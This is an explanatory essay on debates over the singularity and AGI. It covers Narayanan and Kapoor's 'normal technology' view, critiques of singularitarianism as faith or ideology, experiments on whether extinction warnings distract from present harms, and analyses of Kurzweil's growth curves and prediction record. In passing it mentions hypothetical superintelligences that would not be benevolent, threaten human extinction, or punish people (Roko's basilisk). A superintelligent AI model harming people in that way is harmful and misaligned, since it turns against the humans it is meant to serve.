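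Narayanan accepts that the process behind Good's intelligence explosion could end the period in which his own framework applies, which narrows his disagreement with Good's successors. They still disagree about what would happen next, because Narayanan thinks clinical trials, laws and employers' decisions would continue to set the pace of change outside the laboratory.

### What they advise firms and governments to do

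If AGI is not a milestone, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses not to rush to buy half-finished products, and to run careful experiments before automating anything important. They want developers to learn how their customers work. They praise AI code editors, for example, for letting programmers check AI-written code at several levels of detail.

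They reject a government "Manhattan Project for AGI" because officials could not tell when it had succeeded, and better models would not remove the main obstacles to economic benefit. They recommend that governments help firms and workers use AI, including existing AI, productively and safely. They also think American restrictions on selling AI chips to China achieve little. By their estimate, the restrictions widen the American lead by at most a few months, which hardly matters if the benefits take decades to arrive.

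That last conclusion is sound for economic growth but less so for national security. A few months could matter a great deal to a country defending its computer networks, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they have not analysed military AI.

They recommend responding to catastrophic risks with resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harms it cannot foresee. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence, arguing that these would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They still want to know when AI agents become able to have transformative effects in particular fields, and they plan to turn their own project for evaluating agents into a warning system. They consider such abilities necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient. So they accept many capability thresholds in different fields,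 and object mainly to treating one general threshold as decisive.

### Whether the result would still be normal

Some critics accept the slow timetable but dispute the word "normal". In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk recalled being told in California in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within eighteen months, and he shared Narayanan's doubts about such forecasts. But a change on the scale of electricity still seemed "pretty abnormal" to him, even if it took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this point. They write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

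Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the comparison holds. When machines replaced muscles in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed their brains. If machines replace brains as well, it is not obvious what people would move to. Narayanan answers that they would move to judging, evaluating and steering. This works as long as people are better at those things than machines, or society insists that people do them anyway.

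Narayanan relies partly on that insistence. He considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people dystopian even if the systems behave well, and he wants laws and politics to prevent it. That is a recommendation, and it could fail if companies that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that don't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Its popularity isn't evidence against it, but its argument depends on the hope that people will keep control more than the history of electricity justifies, because electricity could not replace managers.

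Narayanan and Kapoor also see a limit to foresight. They decline to describe the world that would follow the advanced AI they foresee, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Vinge placed the limit at superhuman intelligence, but theirs can be much closer, because they think the social effects of even existing AI are unpredictable three to five years ahead. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon. His 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 was, in their words, "eerily accurate" about the technology, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

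## Criticism of the singularity as faith, ideology and distraction

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what AGI would do to society. Other critics ask why so many people in the technology industry expect a singularity, and how that expectation affects what they do.

### The movement and its institutions

In the early 1990s, Max More's Extropy Institute brought together people who hoped to use technology to live far longer, think far better and settle space. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls this the first organised form of transhumanism, the project of taking people beyond the limits of the human body and mind. One Extropian, Mark Potts, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to bring the singularity about.

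Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, describing the singularity as a secular event that would benefit the world and that people could help bring about. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten superintelligence, but within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make it benevolent. The institute held yearly Singularity Summits from 2006 to 2012 and then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kurzweil's 2005 book had given the idea a much larger audience, and in 2009 Singularity University opened at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare leaders for accelerating change.

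According to Fisher and Severini, later writers distanced themselves from the word "singularity", partly because of Kurzweil's apparent mysticism. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys of AI experts for his dates. Fisher and Severini suspect that these surveys reintroduced the old ideas, because people who already took AGI seriously were more likely to answer, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, avoided the word in *The Coming Wave* (2023) but still treated exponential progress as inevitable. The vocabulary returned in 2025 and 2026 with the statements by Musk, Altman and Amodei.

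### The resemblance to religion

Kurzweil's own statements have given his critics plenty of material. Fisher and Severini collect passages in which he calls the singularity humanity's "destiny", describes the spread of order as the purpose of technological change, and expects intelligence to "saturate" the universe. He answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase for it, "the rapture for nerds". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on AI with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which the faithful leave a corrupt world for a perfect one and receive purified bodies. The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn found strong similarities, and possibly a direct historical link, between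 singularitarians and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. The philosopher John Gray also accused Kurzweil of religious reasoning.

The comparison to religion applies to fears about AI as well as hopes for it. In a thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help create it. Commentators have likened it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so great. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the Washington Post who thought warnings of an AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research".

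None of this shows that the forecasts are false. An epidemiologist's warning of a plague may resemble a prophet's, but people can check it by counting infections. Kurzweil similarly replies that his predictions come from data on computing. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan answers a slightly different charge, that the movement is a secular religion invented by atheists who missed the hope that faith provides. Brennan writes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in that.

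The criticism applies better to some of Kurzweil's claims than to others. His statements about destiny are matters of faith, because no record of computer prices could show that the universe has a purpose. But a reader can reject those statements and still keep the price record and his predictions for 2029 and 2045, which, unlike a cosmic purpose, can be proven wrong.

The comparison also points to a possible source of bias. Someone who hopes that machines will save him from death has a motive to read the evidence for the singularity too generously, and someone who finds such a world repugnant has a motive to read it too skeptically. A forecaster's hopes are a good reason to check the forecast, but they don't show whether it is right.

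### Eugenics, funders and the race to AGI

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru offer a political explanation in their 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four look forward to enhanced or post-human minds, which cosmists expect to spread through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their resources, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.

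According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other movements inherited it. Later enthusiasts replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering and other technologies but, in their view, kept the old preoccupation with intelligence and many of the prejudices. Their evidence includes support by members of these movements for the work of Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and IQ.

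They also argue that current and former billionaires with ties to these ideas, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, have paid for much of the research aimed at AGI. Gebru recalls in the Truthdig discussion that more than ten years earlier, most AI researchers laughed at talk of dangerous superintelligence, and she could avoid the people who believed in it. Then those believers began to fund large companies, including Anthropic, and she found that they were "preventing me from doing my job".

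On this account, people who promise paradise and people who warn of extinction belong to the same movement. Torres says they share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres add that talk of extinction helps companies, since a developer can call itself a safety organisation while avoiding responsibility for the harm its products already do.

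Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. A medieval peasant would notice similar agreement between American Republicans and Democrats, who both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Naming the shared assumptions helps outsiders follow the argument.

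Brennan objects that Torres then treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting post-human minds. Brennan also objects that Torres treats extreme thought experiments, such as whether to sacrifice living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, as guides to what members would do. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally regard such conclusions as paradoxes to escape, and that large effective altruist funders still support charities for people alive today. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mostly about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

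The history of eugenics is weak evidence about AI for the same reason that religious history is. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists use without sharing his aims. History matters more in deciding what people should build, because aims, unlike measurements, can carry old values with them.

It is also hard to show that ideology drives the race. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these beliefs. Their explanation is most plausible for the early years, when few investors expected a profit. Once AI products sell, a company has a commercial reason to improve them, and it would probably continue even if every employee who believes in the singularity left.

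Gebru and Torres's strongest argument, which does not depend on a genealogy of ideas, is about testing. A tester can find out whether a program reads chest X-rays correctly, but nobody can list, let alone test, all the uses of a system that its maker sells for any task. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with defined purposes. Brennan, who replies mostly to Torres's essays, does not answer this point. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also argues against AGI as a goal, on the grounds that it has drawn the field into controversy instead of giving researchers a shared aim.

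### Whether fear of the future hides present harms

Many critics think that focusing on a distant threshold takes attention away from present problems. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the press often wrote as if only future technology would raise ethical issues. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories of superintelligence, though important, might distract the public from pressing issues. One remarked that such stories are easy to tell, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

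Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

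Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should have rated these harms lower.

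The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column is an estimate of how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
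| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes went in the direction the critics predicted. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. But in every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

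They also gave both kinds of harm about the same impact score, which is surprising for outcomes as different as lost jobs and a disaster for all humanity. This suggests that the scale measured severity rather poorly.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants could rate both kinds of harm highly because the experiments did not ask them to divide limited resources, such as a parliament's time or a research funder's budget, between the two. The experiments also did not examine the effects of years of such coverage, or whether promises of AGI distract people in a way that warnings do not.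 For example, a politician who expects AGI to solve climate change might put off cutting emissions.

Concern about distant risks does not always draw political attention away from present ones, however. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' alarm while presenting a policy paper on false information online, which is a present harm. One speech is weak evidence, but in this case fear of a distant risk helped draw attention to a more immediate problem.

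Warnings of extinction may hold too little public attention to crowd out other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, report that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They say this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They found more concern when messages dealt with work, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who fear AGI may therefore gain support by talking about present harms.

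### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini ask what people must already believe to expect AGI to transform society, leaving aside whether AGI would be good or bad. They call those who expect this transformationalists and their opponents skeptics, and distinguish a weak and a strong version of each position.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) | Transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) |
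| Skeptics | Long-range forecasting is worthwhile, but transformationalists use the wrong model (the forecaster Theodore Modis) | Such forecasts are meaningless, or matter less than nearer ones (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) |

They trace the disagreement to three questions that, in their view, technical knowledge of AI cannot settle:

1. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise it?
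2. How far back should a forecaster look for patterns, and how far ahead should anyone predict?
3. Will technology keep accelerating, advance steadily or stagnate?

On the first question, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that engineers could build something as poorly understood as intelligence or consciousness. Kurzweil and Acemoglu differ on the second question. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang, while Acemoglu refused to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead. On the third, Fisher and Severini describe a contest between innovations and the bottlenecks that delay them. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each advance makes the next one easier and a singularity becomes possible. If the two keep pace, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stalls.

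Evidence can do more to answer these questions than Fisher and Severini suggest. Economists can measure whether each improvement in a technology takes more research than the last, which bears directly on the third question. The first question may matter less than it seems, because a machine without consciousness could still design better chips, and its effect on the economy would depend on the designs.

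Fisher and Severini claim that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments will spend whatever they can to be first if they believe, as Vinge did, that holding back would let a rival overtake them. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

The claim holds only if AGI is feasible, because belief cannot make an impossible machine work. But belief can affect when AGI arrives and how carefully people build it. The dangerous belief is that AGI is certain to come, because a company that holds it sees nothing to gain from holding back alone. Someone who thinks AGI is only likely can conclude, as Yudkowsky does, that people should slow down. Expecting AGI can therefore lead people to join a race to build it or to campaign against that race, depending on whether they think they have a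 choice.

### Whether the skeptics face the same test

Fisher and Severini examine the skeptics' assumptions and conclude that applying S-curves to all of history assumes what it is meant to explain. One skeptic, Modis, supplied much of the data for *The Singularity Is Near* but thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 percent of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92 percent. He had presented his figure as notional, but the miss illustrates a general difficulty with S-curves, which must have a ceiling that early data seldom reveal. A share of the population can never exceed 100 percent, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for technology as a whole.

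In their conclusion, though, they place a heavy burden of argument only on the transformationalists, who must show that machine intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will persist and that progress will stay exponential. Some transformationalists do not need to show that progress will stay exponential, because AGI could also arrive through steady progress that continued for long enough. A person can therefore expect AGI without believing in Kurzweil's curve.

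It also sets too low a standard of proof for some skeptics. Fisher and Severini's strong skeptics include both people who decline to predict the distant future and people who think non-biological intelligence is impossible. The first group has little to prove, but the claim that AGI is impossible is as bold as the claim that it is inevitable and deserves the same scrutiny.

Even people who decline to predict AGI have to make assumptions about it. A government that plans schools, pensions or power stations for the next thirty years, and leaves AGI out because nobody can foresee it, has in practice planned for a future without it. That assumption can also shape events, since officials who expect no transformation have little reason to prepare for one. Fisher and Severini blame universities for part of the problem, because historians and social scientists long dismissed questions about the far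 future of technology and left the technology industry to debate them without academic criticism.

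## Do past trends support Kurzweil's forecasts?

Modis and Kurzweil studied much of the same history, but Kurzweil saw exponential growth and Modis saw an S-curve. Data alone can hardly settle their disagreement, because the two curves are almost identical until growth is well advanced.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period. Another starts at 1 and at first grows just as fast, but its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. The second quantity follows an S-curve, or logistic curve, and its value after t periods is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2<sup>−t</sup>). The table also includes an S-curve with a ceiling of one million.

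| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods, the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 3 percent. The data points for Kurzweil's computers are scattered much more widely than that around his fitted line, so nobody could tell the curves apart with such data. After ten periods, the lower ceiling is obvious, but the higher one is still invisible. A long run of exponential growth therefore shows that no ceiling was close during the run, but it is little help in estimating how far away the next one is. Anyone who fits an S-curve early faces the same uncertainty, as Modis found with his forecast of internet use.

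Kurzweil expects each computing technology to reach its limits and a new one to replace it, so his forecast depends on the successors arriving. When the economist John Quiggin posted his *Singularity draft review* (2005) of Kurzweil's book, a reader, Tyler Emerson, argued that a century of growth through five technologies put the burden of proof on the doubters. Another reader answered that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Emerson's argument is reasonable for the next decade or so, since engineers have found a successor each time. But five technologies give only four successions, a small sample for a forecast that runs to 2045.

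Even a very good fit to past data can mislead. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes equations by the physicist Heinz von Foerster that matched the history of human population very closely. Extended forward, they predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth slowed from the 1960s onwards, when people began having fewer children. Kurzweil's curve does not have the 1/(1 − t) form of von Foerster's, but both men assumed that whatever had driven past growth would keep driving it.

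### A singularity that is always near

Kelly objected that people at any time during exponential growth could believe a singularity was close. On an ordinary graph, the last stretch of an exponential curve looks like a wall. If someone redraws the graph ten years later, that stretch looks flat and the most recent one looks like a wall. Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, includes a series of such graphs by Philip Winston.

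Kurzweil conceded Kelly's point about the curve's shape but replied, with his Arpanet example, that the level it reaches can still matter. Kelly's objection therefore refutes predictions of a break based only on a graph's shape, but not those based on a separate reason to think a particular level is special. A reader of a later version of the essay made a similar argument about phase transitions. Water heated at a steady rate boils at a definite temperature, but nothing about the heating rate marks that moment. A reply in the thread, apparently by Kelly, agreed and granted that such a transition could come "any day now". But an exponential curve for computing power does not show when to expect it.

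Kelly also argued that people living through such a change would not notice it. In a story he retells, a caveman tells the others around a fire that they are all talking, and they suspect he has been drinking. Kelly expected life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years while something new slowly took shape. His prediction is hard to test because life could seem just as ordinary if no transition were under way.

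### Choosing the milestones

Drum was sympathetic to Kurzweil and already believed that machines would become truly intelligent. In 2005 he criticized Kurzweil's chart of major events in evolution and technology, which stopped about thirty years before the present. It showed inventions several thousand years apart around 10,000 years ago and a few decades apart a century ago. Each gap is very roughly a quarter of the time from then to the present. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart.

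Kurzweil rejected this by email because the chart's time axis is logarithmic, and he later gave the same reason in his reply to Kelly. For forecasting, he pointed to another of his charts, which has an ordinary time axis and shows how long communication technologies such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

Kurzweil was right that Drum's extension of the chart was invalid, but the original chart may not be good evidence of past acceleration. If the gap after each milestone is a quarter of the time from that milestone to the present, every tenfold stretch of time contains about eight milestones. There are about eight between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, and another eight between 1,000 and 100 years ago. People who know recent history in more detail than ancient history could easily produce such a list even if change had been steady. Kelly suggested that Benjamin Franklin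 could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity arriving that year.

Kurzweil tried to remove the effect of personal taste by plotting fifteen lists of key events, from compilers including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists show a similar pattern, so his own preferences did not create it. However, the compilers were all modern people looking back from about the same date, and combining their lists does not remove a bias they share.

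Modis accepted that milestones can measure change but fitted a different curve to them. In his work from 2002 onwards, he defined a milestone's importance as the increase in complexity it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, shorter gaps mean larger increases in complexity. He then fitted a logistic curve to the total. A logistic curve rises fastest at its midpoint, which he placed around 1990. If he is right, people born in the middle of the twentieth century lived through the fastest change there will ever be, and the gaps between milestones should now be getting longer.

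Testing this prediction requires deciding which events since 1990 are as important as the earlier ones. Someone who counts the web, the sequencing of the human genome and large language models as separate milestones will see no slowdown, while someone who treats the web and language models as late consequences of the computer may see one. Modis's fit therefore depends heavily on the assumption that milestones are equally important.

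Kurzweil generally answers predictions of a levelling-off by arguing that physics permits far more computation than people use. Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. That puts any physical limit far beyond present computers, but Modis's ceiling could have other causes, such as cost or the time people need to absorb change.

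### Whether the brain's complexity slows progress

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but disputed the forecast for software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

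Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, further progress requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so understanding tends to slow down instead of growing exponentially. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their argument that Kurzweil's timetable would therefore require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain.

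In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticising, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil also repeated his argument from the small size of the genome. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it with the laws of thermodynamics, which make a gas predictable even though the path of each molecule is not.

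The comparison with gases is weak. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and physicists can repeat their experiments, but computing has had only one history and a handful of major technologies.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) rejected the premise that engineers must understand intelligence before they can reproduce it. He pointed out that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so in his view engineers could copy a brain without a theory of how it worked.

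Events since 2011 have supported a different part of Cannon's argument from the one he emphasised. Nobody has scanned a human brain and run it on a computer, but developers have built very capable systems that they do not fully understand by training neural networks on data. This falls under the third route Allen and Greaves considered, building from scratch. They may well have been right that neuroscience would advance slowly, but that did not hold back AI. It is too early to judge their forecast for 2045.

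Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, had raised a related objection in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006, arguing that Kurzweil had not shown that AI research would succeed. Better scanners and faster computers help researchers, but a graph of those improvements does not show how many ideas are still missing. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, replied in the same journal the next year. He agreed that Kurzweil had no proof, but thought it unreasonable to demand one for a technology forecast. He also considered brain research only one possible route to AGI and preferred to design intelligent systems directly.

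Goertzel's reply makes human-level AI more plausible, because if one route fails, another might work. But it weakens the case for any particular date. Kurzweil based his estimates on the brain's computing power and the progress of brain scanning, and designing AI directly might take much more or much less time and hardware. McDermott's objection therefore still applies to the date, even if proof is too high a standard for the rest of the forecast.

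### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

Quiggin took Moore's law more seriously than anything else in Kurzweil's book. In 2005 he saw no sign that computer technology was slowing down, and he noted that if computing power doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty. But he objected that this could mean two very different things for the economy.

Computers might do mostly the same jobs as before, very fast and at almost no cost. Computing's contribution to economic growth would then fall towards zero, and other industries would carry on as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computing. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where productivity had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades. Around 1990, progress in the parts that engineers could digitise jumped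 to about 70 percent a year, and within fifteen years home connections went from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband. He thought a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it did not produce Kurzweil's singularity.

According to Quiggin, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price changes. If the elasticity is 1, a fall in price increases purchases just enough to keep total spending the same. The table shows what happens at three constant elasticities when the price halves repeatedly.

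| Elasticity | Purchases after the price halves | Spending after the price halves | Spending after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as much | about 1/32 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as much | 32 times as much |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because computing keeps a stable share of the economy only if the elasticity is very close to 1. As computing gets cheaper, its share dwindles if the elasticity is slightly below 1 and gradually grows to dominate the economy if it is slightly above. One reason he suggested the true value might stay near 1 is that some problems resemble weather forecasting, in which each equal improvement requires many times more computation than the last, so even exponentially cheaper computers produce only steady progress. In 2005 he estimated the elasticity to be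 slightly greater than 1.

Quiggin also pointed out how little had changed outside computing. The American edition of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken a century earlier, and Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation before. By his account, believers in the singularity answer that future technology will make such limits irrelevant, for example by letting people send their uploaded minds at the speed of light. He found this unconvincing because nanotechnology, which was supposed to help make it possible, had produced a lot of hype and little progress.

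Quiggin saw little reason to change the review when he reposted it on Crooked Timber as *Singularity review repost* (2012). He published it again in October 2026, when a discussion of AI and economic growth reminded him that he had already written the relevant analysis. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), Quiggin joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. Six weeks later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he applied his test to the AI boom. The price of running AI models was falling fast and demand was rising fast, but he doubted that demand would grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He thought AI was a bit more likely to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, but added that nobody could be sure.

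Quiggin's argument shows that exponential growth in computing need not produce exponential growth in the economy. It can't be used to predict whether it will, because the elasticity of demand for computing is not fixed. People use a chatbot more when it gets cheaper, but an AI system that can do a whole job competes for the money employers now spend on wages, which is a far larger market. Quiggin accepts that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents were built, and past demand for computers is weak evidence of how much people would pay for such agents. His original review did not dismiss the possibility of such growth, and said that even a small chance of it would be worth planning for.

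### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil's past forecasts offer another test, and he has graded them himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", or 86 percent in total. He judged another 17 partly correct and three wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who has studied predictions about AI, reported a less flattering result. He divided the same predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. One of them rated every statement. A separate group, recruited through a site called Youtopia, also rated them. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's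 *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the breakdown. In the table, the volunteers' figures combine "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false".

| Year predicted | Judge | Statements | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
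| 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 differ largely because some people read the wording more generously than others. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. If a technology was a few years late, he called the prediction essentially correct because his book made its forecasts by decade.

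Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few mistakes and ignored the rest, but Armstrong's exercise covered the whole list. Readers suggested that some volunteers might have scored predictions too low because they did not know how widespread a new technology was. Some features of the list, however, inflate the scores. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the first false could hardly avoid marking the second true. Many of his predictions about computers also depend on the same trend and would probably succeed or fail together.

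The main complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* is that his predictions are hard to score. A percentage also means little without knowing how other people would have done with equally specific predictions. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil's own figure of 86 percent is more widely known, however. *futurist predictions*, a review of several forecasters' records on danluu.com, notes that people often repeat it.

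The results for 2019 are considerably worse. The volunteers unanimously rated five predictions as plainly false, all of them about virtual reality or communication at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second most accurate, and more impressive, was that people would use strong encryption while databases recorded nearly every move they made.

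One reader of the 2009 assessment, looking ahead to the 2019 predictions, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. For example, carbon nanotube chips had not replaced silicon, but speech recognition and machine translation had recently become good enough for everyday use. If this reader is right, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI, which is mainly about software, may deserve more weight than his overall score suggests. But his general tendency to expect things too early counts against the 2029 date, and nobody can tell from this record which effect is stronger.

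### The date of 2029 beside current forecasts

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is no longer unusual, although current forecasters define the milestone in different ways.

On 26 July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a forecast of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters. That question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics test, and learn an old video game. Another Metaculus question, with about 1,900 forecasters, showed October 2032. It requires a longer and harder Turing test, broad expert knowledge, programming skill and the ability to assemble a model car.

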